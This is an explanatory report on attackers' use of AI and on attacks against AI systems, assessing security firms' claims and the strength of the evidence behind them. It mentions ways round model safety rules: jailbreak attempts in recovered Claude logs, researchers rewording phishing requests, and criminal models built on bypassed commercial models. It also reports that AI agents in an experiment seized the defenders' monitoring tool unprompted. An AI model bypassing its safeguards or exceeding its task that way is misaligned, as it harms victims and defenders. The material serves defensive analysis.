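# AI in cyberattacks and attacks on AI systems: what security firms report and how good the evidence is

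## Who reports on AI in cyberattacks and what they can see

Attackers use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks such as writing deceptive emails, building malicious software (malware) and looking for flaws in programs. They also attack AI systems. They steal models or run them at someone else's expense, tamper with the software that connects a model to a company's data, and plant instructions where a model will read and follow them. Most public knowledge of both kinds of attack comes from security firms, AI companies and government agencies, which publish what they observe.

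The May 2026 issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) publishes every few months, has one part on attackers' use of AI and another on attacks on AI systems, but the two overlap. The criminal group TeamPCP appears in the part on attacks on AI systems because it slipped malicious code into software that companies use to reach AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), TeamPCP also used an AI coding chatbot to plan and run a mass theft of login details.

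"Model" here means a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and writes text and code. A model on its own only answers. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Scaffolding is the code and tools that let the model act this way. It can be minimal. In the theft of login details, the attacker needed only the chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents.

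### The steps of a break-in

A break-in follows much the same course with or without AI. Attackers first find out who works at the target, who can approve a payment and which systems face the internet. They then prepare, for example by renting servers and writing or buying malware. They often get in through a deceptive email (phishing), a stolen password or a software flaw the victim has not fixed. The first computer they reach is seldom the one they want, so they look around, collect more passwords and move from computer to computer until they find something valuable. Spies copy the data and try to stay unnoticed. Criminals may also encrypt the victim's files or threaten to publish them, and demand money.

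Most reports name these steps with ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". Its two main kinds of entry are tactics, which are the attacker's aims, and techniques, which are methods of achieving them. Phishing, for example, is technique T1566 and serves the tactic Initial Access. The part of the catalogue covering ordinary business networks had 15 tactics and 222 techniques as of April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

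Google ended its May report with a list of the ATT&CK techniques for which it had seen attackers use AI directly. The table below compares that list with the steps of a break-in.

| Step | ATT&CK tactic | Uses of AI on Google's May 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Reconnaissance | Asking a model for a company's organisation chart, its business partners or the computer a particular person uses |
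| Preparing tools | Resource Development | Developing malware and exploits; opening model accounts in bulk |
| Getting in | Initial Access | Researching victims and writing phishing emails |
| Avoiding notice | Defense Evasion | Padding malware with harmless code; rewriting it so that its file signature changes |
| Looking around, collecting passwords, moving on | Discovery, Credential Access, Lateral Movement | None |
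| Controlling the machines | Command and Control | Writing software to manage a chain of relay machines |
| Gathering data and copying it out | Collection, Exfiltration | None |
| Encrypting or destroying data | Impact | None |

Nine of the 13 entries on the list are in the first two rows, which cover work an attacker does before touching the victim's network. But the November 2025 issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* had already described a suspected Chinese group that asked Gemini, Google's own model, for help with tasks done once inside a network, including lateral movement and getting data out. The empty rows probably reflect where Google was looking more than what attackers were doing.

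ATT&CK changes over time, which can confuse readers who compare reports. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Defense Impairment covers attempts to break security tools "so defenders can't see or trust what's happening". Google's May list, published two weeks later, still uses the old name, as does a tool that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, built on the catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October announced more coverage of AI, including new techniques that concern AI or depend on it and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE also keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks that involve AI systems. These include attacks that use AI as a tool as well as attacks that target it. For example, Google filed the Android malware PROMPTSPY, which uses a model as its tool, under ATLAS.

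### What each kind of publisher can see

No publisher observes all of these steps. A model provider, a company that runs an AI model for customers, can read the prompts it receives and connect them to accounts. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. Model providers see an attacker's preparations more closely than anyone else does. In one case from Google's November 2025 report, an Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that still contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key.

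It is much harder for a provider to follow what happens after the model answers. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) says the company had begun to see direct and indirect links between misuse of Gemini and real operations. One unidentified group used Gemini to look for certain email addresses, and soon afterwards Google saw it send phishing emails to the same accounts. In a less direct case, a Chinese group compiled information on people in Pakistan and later included similar targets in a campaign, but Google saw no attack that came directly from the research. Google could look for such matches because it also tracks attacks by other means. A provider with only its own logs would have seen the requests but not what the groups did afterwards.

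Malicious prompts can also look innocent. Attackers have posed to Gemini as students and as contestants in hacking competitions, and a real student might ask the same questions. Providers also can't see what attackers do on a rival's model or on an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so anyone can run it privately. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects one China-linked group of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, which would have kept its prompts hidden from any provider.

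Firms that protect computers ("endpoints") and email see attacks when they reach customers. Their products send back telemetry (data about the machines and networks they watch), and email firms can examine the messages themselves. The *AI Security 2026 Report* from Sophos (2026), a British endpoint firm, draws on observations across more than 625,000 customer organisations, as well as the firm's investigations and laboratory work. Coverage on this scale helps a firm notice that an attack is spreading. But the firm sees only its own customers, and they receive a finished email or file with no record of how the attacker made it. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that AI's part in building malware is "often invisible in the finished artifact". Investigators then have to infer it, with varying certainty.

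Incident responders, the firms that victims hire to investigate and repair a break-in, see fewer cases but in far more depth, because they can examine logs, disks and any tools the intruder left behind. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google-owned Mandiant, draws on over 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Its emphasis differs from that of Google's AI reports. The foreword relies on GTIG's reporting for the statement that attackers are adopting AI, and it concludes from Mandiant's own findings that the urgent task is to fix the human and systemic failures that let intruders in. Investigators can learn a lot from this work about unpatched software and stolen passwords, but less about what the intruder typed into a chatbot. Responders also miss break-ins that victims never noticed or handled alone, and most failed attempts.

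Threat intelligence is collected and interpreted information about attackers, their tools and their operations. The firms and research teams that produce it gather malware samples, read criminal forums and look for servers that attackers have left open to the internet. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security firm, covered both malware and criminal markets in its July 2026 report. Such material shows what tools exist, but it is weaker evidence of what attackers have done with them. When Google first described PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Gemini to rewrite its code, it judged that the program was still in testing and could not compromise a victim's machine. Forum advertisements are even weaker evidence because sellers exaggerate. Google found that Xanthorox, sold as an independent criminal model, ran on commercial models whose safety rules its makers had bypassed. Open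 servers can reveal a lot, but they come from careless attackers, and there is no reason to think that careful ones work the same way.

Governments receive reports from victims, and their police and intelligence services have sources that no company has. In 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware that gets its commands by querying an AI model, after Russian state hackers had used it against Ukrainian targets. In September 2026 SecurityWeek pointed readers to details from CISA about Chinese "distillation" of American models, which means training a copy on many answers from another company's model. Agencies cannot count incidents that nobody detects or reports to them, and they may withhold what they learn from secret sources.

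Publishers partly make up for these gaps by exchanging indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a file's fingerprint or a server's address, that others can use to look for the same attacker. But the same malware or group can have several names. CERT-UA called its discovery LAMEHUG, while Google tracks the same malware as PROMPTSTEAL. Google tracks TeamPCP as UNC6780. The Iranian group that appeared as APT42 in Google's February report had become Calanque Ion by September. Anyone who adds up cases from several publishers, or from several issues of one publisher's reports, can easily count the same attacker twice.

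### Google's reports from November 2025 to November 2026

Google has several of these views. Its May report lists Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and GTIG's own research as its sources. Because the series combines these sources and comes out regularly, it is the most convenient guide to how the reported attacks have changed.

The issue of 5 November 2025 is subtitled *Advances in Threat Actor Usage of AI Tools*. Its main news was malware that calls a model while running, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Of the five malware families it listed, Google classed two as experimental and three as observed in operations. The February 2026 issue, subtitled *Distillation, Experimentation, and (Continued) Integration of AI for Adversarial Use*, sounds more hesitant. Google named new cases, including the malware HONESTCUE and the phishing kit COINBAIT, but had not seen state hackers or propaganda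 groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities". According to *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Sandra Joyce, who heads Google Threat Intelligence, still held in April that mass attacks run entirely by agents had not been widely observed.

The series turned to software flaws in its 11 May issue, *Adversaries Leverage AI for Vulnerability Exploitation, Augmented Operations, and Initial Access*. In it, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. (A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker has released a fix.) The issue also covered PROMPTSPY, TeamPCP's attacks on AI software, and CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families used against Ukraine.

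Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 8 September 2026 is subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy – The Evolution of Adversarial AI*. Its leading case is the theft of thousands of login details in under six hours. SecurityWeek attributes the theft to TeamPCP, while SiliconANGLE mentions only a suspected financially motivated attacker. Despite the subtitle, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. It had seen only an attempt by a suspected Chinese espionage group to design one with Gemini.

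At the end of October, Google and Mandiant published guidance on ARTEX and similar agentic offensive frameworks, software that directs agents through the steps of a break-in. On 16 November 2026, Google published an issue of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, which describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. Google's analysts believe that Russian-speaking hackers used it to carry out the first attack in which no person took part at any stage of the intrusion, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). The report also names two open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, that attackers had used against organisations in the United States and Asia. Google called the change a critical inflection point, and on the same day it advertised a defence product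 in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

The direction of the series is fairly clear, but its pace is harder to judge because each issue covers an earlier period. The September issue covered the second quarter, so its statement that fully autonomous attacks had not appeared describes the spring more than the late summer. The change by November was therefore less abrupt than the publication dates make it look. A "first" in the series means the first that Google has seen.

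Other publishers describe the same year differently. In July, two months before Google reported no fully autonomous attacks, Check Point Research wrote that AI "now runs the operation". The two accounts are compatible if Check Point means that a model does the hands-on work during an intrusion, and Google counts an attack as fully autonomous only when no human is involved at any stage. Sophos found that AI was making attacks faster but had seen only limited evidence of entirely new types. Google's November claim is consistent with that finding, because it concerns who directs the steps of a break-in, and those steps may not be new.

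## How investigators establish that an attacker used AI

Attackers rarely explain how they work, so a claim like Google's about exploit_agent depends on what evidence the investigators could obtain. The six main kinds, from strongest to weakest, are a model provider's logs, prompts or chat logs from an attacker's server, malware that calls a model, the style of code or text, the speed of the activity, and the attacker's own boasts. This ranking applies only to whether the attacker used AI at all. Evidence that settles this may not show whether the attack succeeded or how much of it AI carried out.

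### Logs, recovered prompts and malware that calls a model

A provider's logs record which account sent which prompt, when, and what the model answered. Investigators can also use them to infer a purpose that the user never stated. For example, Google watched the Chinese group APT27 use Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a fleet of devices. One setting fixed the number of relays at three, while an ordinary virtual private network usually has one. Google concluded that the group was probably building a network to hide where its attacks came from.

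A provider's logs don't record what a user did with the model's answer. Google saw propagandists ask Gemini for articles and other material, for example, but did not find that material in circulation. Outsiders usually see only the provider's summary and perhaps a sample prompt, so they have to trust the provider's judgement about who was behind an account.

An attacker can also make each request look harmless. In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) split each of 24 attack campaigns into 4 to 16 small requests and sent them in separate sessions. They rewrote the requests until an automated safety check accepted each one on its own. Detectors that linked a user's sessions still identified most of the malicious activity, with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). The harmless sessions in the test were synthetic, so real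 traffic may be harder to sort. A single harmless-looking conversation proves little about what a user is doing, and an attacker can make the requests harder to link by spreading them over several providers.

Files from an attacker's server can connect prompts given to an AI model to the damage. The security firm Oasis Security analysed data from the infrastructure of someone who had broken into Mexican government systems. It found logs of conversations with Claude, including attempts to get round the model's safety rules, along with operational files and traces of stolen data. The attacker had collected about 150 gigabytes of data.

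Recovered files are slightly weaker evidence than a provider's logs because the attacker controlled them and could have edited, deleted or planted some. They may also be incomplete, since work done by hand leaves no chat log. Instructions written for an agent show what the attacker wanted it to do, but the agent may have failed. An agent's report of success can also be wrong, so investigators need the victim's logs to check it.

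When malware calls an AI model, investigators can find the evidence in its code. In the Android malware PROMPTSPY, Google found a fixed prompt, the name of a Gemini model and code that turns the model's answers into taps and swipes on the screen. This proves that the developers built the malware to use AI. But a separate routine adds the goal, so the fixed prompt alone does not show everything the developers meant the malware to do. The code alone also cannot show that the malware reached a victim. If the code contains a working access key, the model's provider may be able to look up the account and see whether it sent any requests.

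### Inference from style

Most malware does not call a model, and investigators who suspect that a model wrote it have to judge by its style. In CANFAIL, Google found comments describing whole blocks of code as unused. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving status in 32 places, which has nothing to do with its job of downloading other malware. Google took both as signs that a model had written the unneeded code. Google also relies on style, including tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score, to argue that one zero-day exploit was the first developed by AI.

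How strongly such a sign suggests that AI wrote a script depends on how common AI-written scripts are. Suppose, with invented figures, that telltale comments appear in 60% of AI-written malicious scripts and 10% of human-written ones. If 500 of 1,000 scripts are AI-written, the comments appear in 300 of those and in 50 of the 500 human-written ones, so a script with the comments has a 300/350, or 86%, chance of being AI-written. If only 100 of the 1,000 are AI-written, the comments appear in 60 of those and in 90 of the 900 human-written ones, and the chance falls to 60/150, or 40%.

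In general, if p is the share of scripts that are AI-written, Bayes' theorem gives

P(AI-written, given the comments) = 0.6p / (0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)).

There is no reliable figure for the share of attackers who use AI to write code. That share has almost certainly risen since 2023, so an investigator who concludes from the same evidence that an attacker used AI is more likely to be right now than then. The conclusion is also less informative, because using AI to write code no longer distinguishes an attacker from other programmers.

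A missing sign doesn't prove that a person wrote the script either. If half the scripts are AI-written, a model wrote 200 of the 650 without the comments, or 31%, and an attacker can delete comments in seconds. Several signs together help only if they are independent. A second, independent sign with the same rates would raise the 40% to 80%, but long comments and tidy formatting often occur together, in people's code as well as in models'.

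Software can detect AI-written code better than a person who looks for comments. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained one version of a small code model on human-written files and another on AI-written files. They compared the probabilities the two versions gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a new file. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of human-written files by mistake, their best detector caught 48% of the files in which AI had written some or all of the code. If a tenth of all files contained AI-written code, about 84% of the files this detector flagged would contain it.

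That average combines very different results. The detector's macro F1, the average of its scores for the two classes, was between 83 and 91 out of 100 on files that a model had written from scratch. It was only about 50 where a model had just filled gaps in a person's code, and where labeling every file as human would have scored about 40. Six older methods, which rely on machine-written code being more predictable, did no better than chance overall. Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary public code, whereas malware authors often scramble theirs on purpose.

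Detectors may also go out of date. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) points out that researchers usually test them on a fixed set of existing models, so it is unclear how well they work on newer ones. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on four models that were not used in its training, and it worked about as well, but those models were of roughly the same generation. Style is even weaker evidence in a short phishing email, where fluent text can come from a model, a translation tool or a good writer.

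### Speed and boasts

Speed is a sign of automation, but not necessarily of AI. In experiments reported in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), AI agents attacked practice networks, and one made more than 50,000 attempts to guess passwords. The agents used standard tools such as the password guesser Hydra, and a person running the same tool would leave much the same trace.

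The timing of an attacker's activity is better evidence of AI use when the activity is both fast and adaptive. If sensible corrections repeatedly follow failed commands within seconds, the source is unlikely to be a simple script or a person who has to read each error message. But a well-built conventional program can also handle errors it expects, and a team working in shifts can keep going all night. These patterns are therefore best used to support stronger evidence.

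An attacker's own claim to have used AI is the weakest evidence. Mehta and colleagues list as unconfirmed a forum claim that involved a zero-day in Citrix software and Hexstrike-AI, a framework for directing agents. In May 2026 Google described a suspected Chinese group that had used Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm. Google's report shows that real attackers use the tool, but it does not confirm the forum claim about Citrix.

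### Who wrote the code, found the method and carried out the attack

Reports often conflate three claims: that AI wrote the code, that AI found the method and that AI carried out the attack. The code's style is evidence only about the first. A person can find a flaw by hand and then have a model write the script that exploits it, and the script will look the same as if the model had found the flaw too.

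To show that a model found the method, investigators need the conversation in which the model found it. Without that, they have to rely on weaker arguments. Google, for example, argued that the zero-day was the sort of logical error that models are good at spotting. To show that AI carried out an attack, investigators need records of an agent choosing and running commands, preferably with matching entries in the victim's logs. None of the claims implies the others, because an agent can run a whole break-in with tools that people wrote years ago, and a person can launch malware written entirely by a model.

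Malware that calls a model complicates this further, because people may have written the program even though the model writes more code each time the program runs. This caused some of the confusion in the best-known case of 2025.

### PromptLock

On 25 August 2025 Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the Slovak security firm ESET, noticed an unusual program on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for many antivirus products to scan. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. (Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment.)

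The program contained fixed prompts and the name of an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss:20b. It sent the prompts to the model, which wrote short scripts to search the computer, copy selected files and encrypt them. These findings came directly from the code and were correct.

The file also contained signs that it was not a finished criminal tool. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*, a function for destroying data looked incomplete, and the sample payment address seemed to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's anonymous creator. ESET knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded the file, and it had seen no attacks in its telemetry. It said from the start that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept. Even so, CyberScoop's article opened with ESET's claim to have found the first such ransomware "in the wild",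 which normally means in use against real victims.

The program turned out to come from New York University (NYU). Md Raz, a doctoral student there, said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. ESET had found it without knowing its origin. On 3 September ESET added a note about the academic project to its announcement but stood by its claim to have found the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

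Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) studied in *Ransomware 3.0* whether a model could run every stage of a ransomware attack once the program was on a computer. They left out how the malware gets in, spreads to other machines and evades security products, and how the criminals negotiate payment. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says the program does not work outside a laboratory.

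A sample in a repository can show what a program is designed to do, which model it calls and which parts are unfinished. The upload record adds a date and perhaps a country. Neither can show who wrote the program, whether it ever ran on a victim's computer or why someone uploaded it. Victims, researchers and criminals checking whether antivirus products recognise their work all have reason to use such a site. A firm's telemetry can provide some evidence about victims, but it has limits. Raz said that the prototype had escaped detection by every major antivirus vendor, so an absence of alerts before ESET's discovery would have been weak evidence that it had no victims.

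Not every source reflects the correction. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, classes PromptLock as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had used it to cause harm. But *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), published nine months after ESET's note, still lists PromptLock among malware "found in the wild".

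Claims about what the AI did were also confused. In an interview that ESET published, the interviewer asked Cherepanov how he could be certain that the OpenAI model had created the malware. He answered that the code contained references to the model. Those references prove that the program calls the model, not that the model created it. The NYU team had created the program.

### How two catalogues grade the evidence

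Some of this confusion is avoidable if whoever collects the cases states how good the evidence is for each. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online index of reported attacks, has three grades:

- **Confirmed:** the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI. It must have evidence such as provider logs, recovered prompts, a recording, forensic detail or malware that calls a model.
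- **Strong:** a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from what the attacker left behind, such as comments in the code.
- **Suspected:** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, comes from a single secondary source or rests on the attacker's own claim.

These rules follow much the same order as the ranking above. For example, an April 2024 entry about the group TA547 and a PowerShell script linked to a model is graded "strong".

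The index has a separate label for how much of the attack AI ran, from assisting a human to running on its own. For example, it grades APT42's use of Gemini in phishing in January 2025 as "confirmed", but labels it only as assistance to a human. The index is based on published reports, so its grades depend on the honesty and competence of the original publisher. Of its 289 entries up to 17 November 2026, 201 have only one independent publisher.

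The incident tables in Mehta and colleagues' paper have a similar evidence column. A tick means direct observation of AI use, either in a provider's telemetry or in deployed malware that calls a model. A tilde means that the publisher inferred it, and a blank means that it is unknown or unconfirmed. The tables cover 35 incident reports, but in eight of them, including the one on the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, nobody has claimed that AI played a part. Mehta and colleagues included these to test whether their method could also break up ordinary attacks into innocent-looking requests. Of the other 27 reports, 18 have a tick, four have a tilde and five have a blank.

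The five blanks have little in common. Two are Microsoft statistics, one is the market for criminal models, and two are PROMPTFLUX and MalTerminal, malware that calls a model. Mehta and colleagues list PROMPTFLUX as an unfinished sample and MalTerminal as a proof of concept. Their code makes the use of AI clear, but it is uncertain whether anyone has attacked with them. The same was true of PromptLock. A single evidence grade cannot show whether the doubt is about the use of AI or about whether an attack took place, so readers have to check.

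### Agents that imitate known groups

Investigators also use an attacker's methods to work out who the attacker is. Hacking groups tend to reuse techniques, and ATT&CK has a page for each known group listing the ones it has used. Balassone and colleagues argue that AI undermines this form of attribution, because an AI agent can follow such a page as instructions for imitating the group.

They tested the idea with agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received instructions based on the ATT&CK page of one of five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. In 20 experiments on two practice networks, the agents faced an AI defender that had a 30-minute head start. All ten attacks on a simulated company network succeeded, compromising 2 to 12 machines each. The ten attacks on a military network, which had stronger barriers between its parts, failed or ended in stalemate.

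On the company network, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used were listed on the page of the group they were imitating. The match was closest for the Russian group APT29 (33 of 41 techniques) and weakest for the North Korean Lazarus Group (21 of 38). Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a capable model could now pass for a state's hackers, and that false-flag attacks, which are meant to incriminate someone else, have become easy.

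A match of 80% points to APT29 only if the same techniques fit other groups much less well, and many groups scan networks and steal passwords. All the agents began with the same scanning and password guessing, whichever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten company experiments, they also took over Velociraptor, the defenders' own monitoring tool, although none of their instructions called for it. Differences between the groups appeared only in later steps. Balassone and colleagues write that a defender could not tell the groups apart because the imitation is "too generic". An analyst might then be unable to name any group, rather than blame the wrong one. The study did not test which would happen, because it measured technique matches and did not ask analysts to identify the attackers.

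The study also used only one attacking model and, for the main experiments, one scaffold. A smaller check with a different scaffold gave similar match rates for two of the groups. The agents did not reproduce the groups' custom malware, encrypted control channels or efforts to remove traces. They also did not get in by phishing, as the real groups often do. Several authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent framework, and another works for the company that supplied the practice networks.

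Security firms already know that techniques alone don't reliably identify an attacker. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* starts from the fact that many attackers use the same tools and share infrastructure. The firm uses a version of the Diamond Model, which connects an attacker with its capabilities, infrastructure and victims. An AI agent can copy techniques from a public page much more easily than it can obtain a group's private malware or control its servers. Attribution based on that malware and those servers should therefore be more reliable than attribution based on techniques alone, at least until attackers steal or share them too.

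## Phishing, cloned voices and false identities

Criminals also use AI to imitate people their victims trust, such as a boss, a government minister or a suitable candidate for a job. This kind of fraud often needs no break-in, because the victim hands over the money or the access. Online fraud accounted for almost 85% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported losing in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

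### Researching a target and writing the message

To deceive one particular person by email (spear phishing), an attacker first has to find out where that person works, on what and with whom. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this research and then writes and sends the email. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web, usually read two to five sources about the target and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned into an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Doing the same work by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. The tool took none of their time and cost about four cents per email.

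The researchers still had to recruit the targets, write detailed instructions for the model and plan to send the emails in small batches to get past spam filters. The targets had also given their university and field, which made it easier to find the right person. Most models refused to write anything called a phishing email, but the researchers got round this easily, since such an email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

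Real attackers use models for the same tasks. As described earlier, Google saw one group look for email addresses with Gemini and then send phishing emails to those accounts. North Korean groups have also used AI to imitate companies' internal messages fluently in several languages, according to a CyberScoop report on Microsoft's research.

### The origin of the 54% figure

In its annual *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) stated that AI-automated phishing emails achieved click rates of 54%, compared with 12% for "standard attempts". The passage describes how phishing had changed over the past year, so readers could easily take these figures for measurements of real attacks. Microsoft gives no source directly after them, but two sentences later, in a note on the profits of AI phishing, it cites Heiding and colleagues, whose experiment produced exactly these two percentages. The figures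 almost certainly come from that experiment and not from Microsoft's telemetry.

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and email lists at universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants expected targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and recorded who clicked the emailed link.

| Group | Email | Clicked |
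|---|---|---|
| Control | An ordinary spam email, reworded until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | One email for the whole group, offering work on university research projects | 54% |
| AI | A personal email for each participant, with no human help | 54% |
| AI with human help | The same, but a person could correct the research or the text | 56% |

Microsoft left out the human experts, who did exactly as well as the AI. The 54% and 12% therefore compare a well-designed email with a poor one. AI was not necessary to write the good one, so the figures do not show that AI makes phishing 4.5 times as effective, although Microsoft's wording suggests it does. The experiment does support the claim that a model could match this particular human email at a much lower cost per target. It does not show that AI equals the best a person can do, because the experts wrote one message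 for 25 people instead of tailoring it to each.

The groups were also small, with 25 people in each. About three people clicked in the control group and 13 or 14 in the AI group, so the 95% confidence intervals for the click rates are roughly 4% to 30% and 35% to 72%. The AI emails almost certainly drew more clicks than the spam, but the true ratio could be far from 4.5. A click is also only the first step in an attack, and nobody had to give away a password or send money. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have seen the email, in which case the click rate among those who did would be higher.

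In an earlier experiment, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69–79% for emails that people had designed with a set of rules for persuasion. Heiding and colleagues see their 2024 result as evidence that AI improved greatly within a year. They are probably right, but the human emails also did worse in 2024 than in 2023, so differences between the experiments may explain part of the narrower gap.

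Microsoft's other claim from the same source, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, comes from an economic calculation for large numbers of targets, and nobody has measured such an increase in criminals' actual profits.

### Cloned voices and fake meetings

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of a person to reproduce their voice. A fraudster can type words for the cloned voice to speak, or talk into a microphone while the software changes their voice into the cloned one. Software can also alter existing video so that someone appears to say new words, or put another face over the fraudster's during a live call. A fraudster who prepares altered footage in advance does not need anyone to perform on camera, but cannot use it to answer unexpected questions.

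In the best-known case, from January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer. It mentioned "secret transactions", and the employee suspected phishing, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake videos looked so real that an employee agreed to send them*. The employee stopped doubting the message after a video call with what looked like the officer and several colleagues, but every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The employee then sent HK$200 million (about US$26 million) in 15 transfers, police told the news agency AFP (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The police did not name the company, and Arup's name became public only in May, when Fortune (2024) and others reported it.

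HuffPost's *Company Loses Millions After Employee Duped By Video Call Deepfakes* cites a police officer who said the fraudsters had found YouTube video and audio of the people they imitated. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the fake company officer spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. This would fit footage prepared in advance, but much of the public account depends on the employee's memory.

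A Singapore case from May 2026 is better documented because the police obtained footage of the call. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes how it began. A businessman received a WhatsApp message that showed the photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet and invited him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. An email from a free Proton account asked for urgent funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. It included a letter of guarantee, supposedly signed by the prime minister, that promised repayment within 15 business days. The businessman signed a non-disclosure agreement, which gave him a reason not to ask anyone for advice.

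He then joined a Zoom meeting that appeared to include Singapore's president and prime minister, the Canadian foreign minister and representatives of the investment firm BlackRock. Afterwards he transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million by the South China Morning Post's conversion). He discovered the fraud when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May.

The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists three signs that the call was faked: the speech did not match the speakers' lips, all of it came through one account, and the background was distorted. The first two show that someone dubbed recordings and played them back, which is possible without AI. But the false prime minister also acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks, which no genuine recording could have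 contained. This and the distorted background make the police's conclusion that AI was involved convincing, although they do not name the software or say how much of the call it produced.

After the fake meeting, a fraudster posing as a lawyer contacted the victim and persuaded him to pay. The group also needed a company bank account to receive the transfers. In earlier cases that followed the same pattern, the police had charged three people over suspected SIM card offences. The Arup money went to five local bank accounts. AI can forge the face and voice, but someone still has to open or obtain the accounts and move the money on before a bank stops it. Microsoft describes regional centres of email fraud where groups recruit "money mules", people who pass on stolen funds.

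Some frauds also require months of conversation. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them. A model could write many of the messages, but these organisations evidently still found it worthwhile to hold people captive.

### Invented job applicants

North Korea uses false identities to get its citizens hired as remote IT workers abroad. Microsoft estimates that these workers send tens of thousands of job applications a month and that the scheme earns the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some workers have turned to extortion after employers discovered them. The scheme began more than a decade ago, before today's AI tools existed, and Microsoft does not estimate how much of the income depends on those tools.

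Microsoft reported in 2026 that the workers first search company websites and job portals for open technical posts and study how each employer recruits. They then need an identity. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after the firm's label for the group behind much of this activity, reports that workers used AI to replace the photos in stolen identity and employment documents and to make their own portraits look more professional. By 2026 Microsoft had seen them do this with the Faceswap application, according to CyberScoop. Some used the same AI-generated photo for several invented people, which is useful evidence for connecting applications that otherwise seem unrelated.

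ITPro's *Is your new hire an AI clone?* reports that voice-changing software can hide an accent in an interview. Once hired, workers also use AI for their messages to colleagues. But a person still has to hold the job, often while avoiding the camera, and someone has to receive the company laptop. Microsoft advises employers to compare the employee on camera with whoever accepted the laptop, presumably because they may be different people.

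### The AI Security Institute's test

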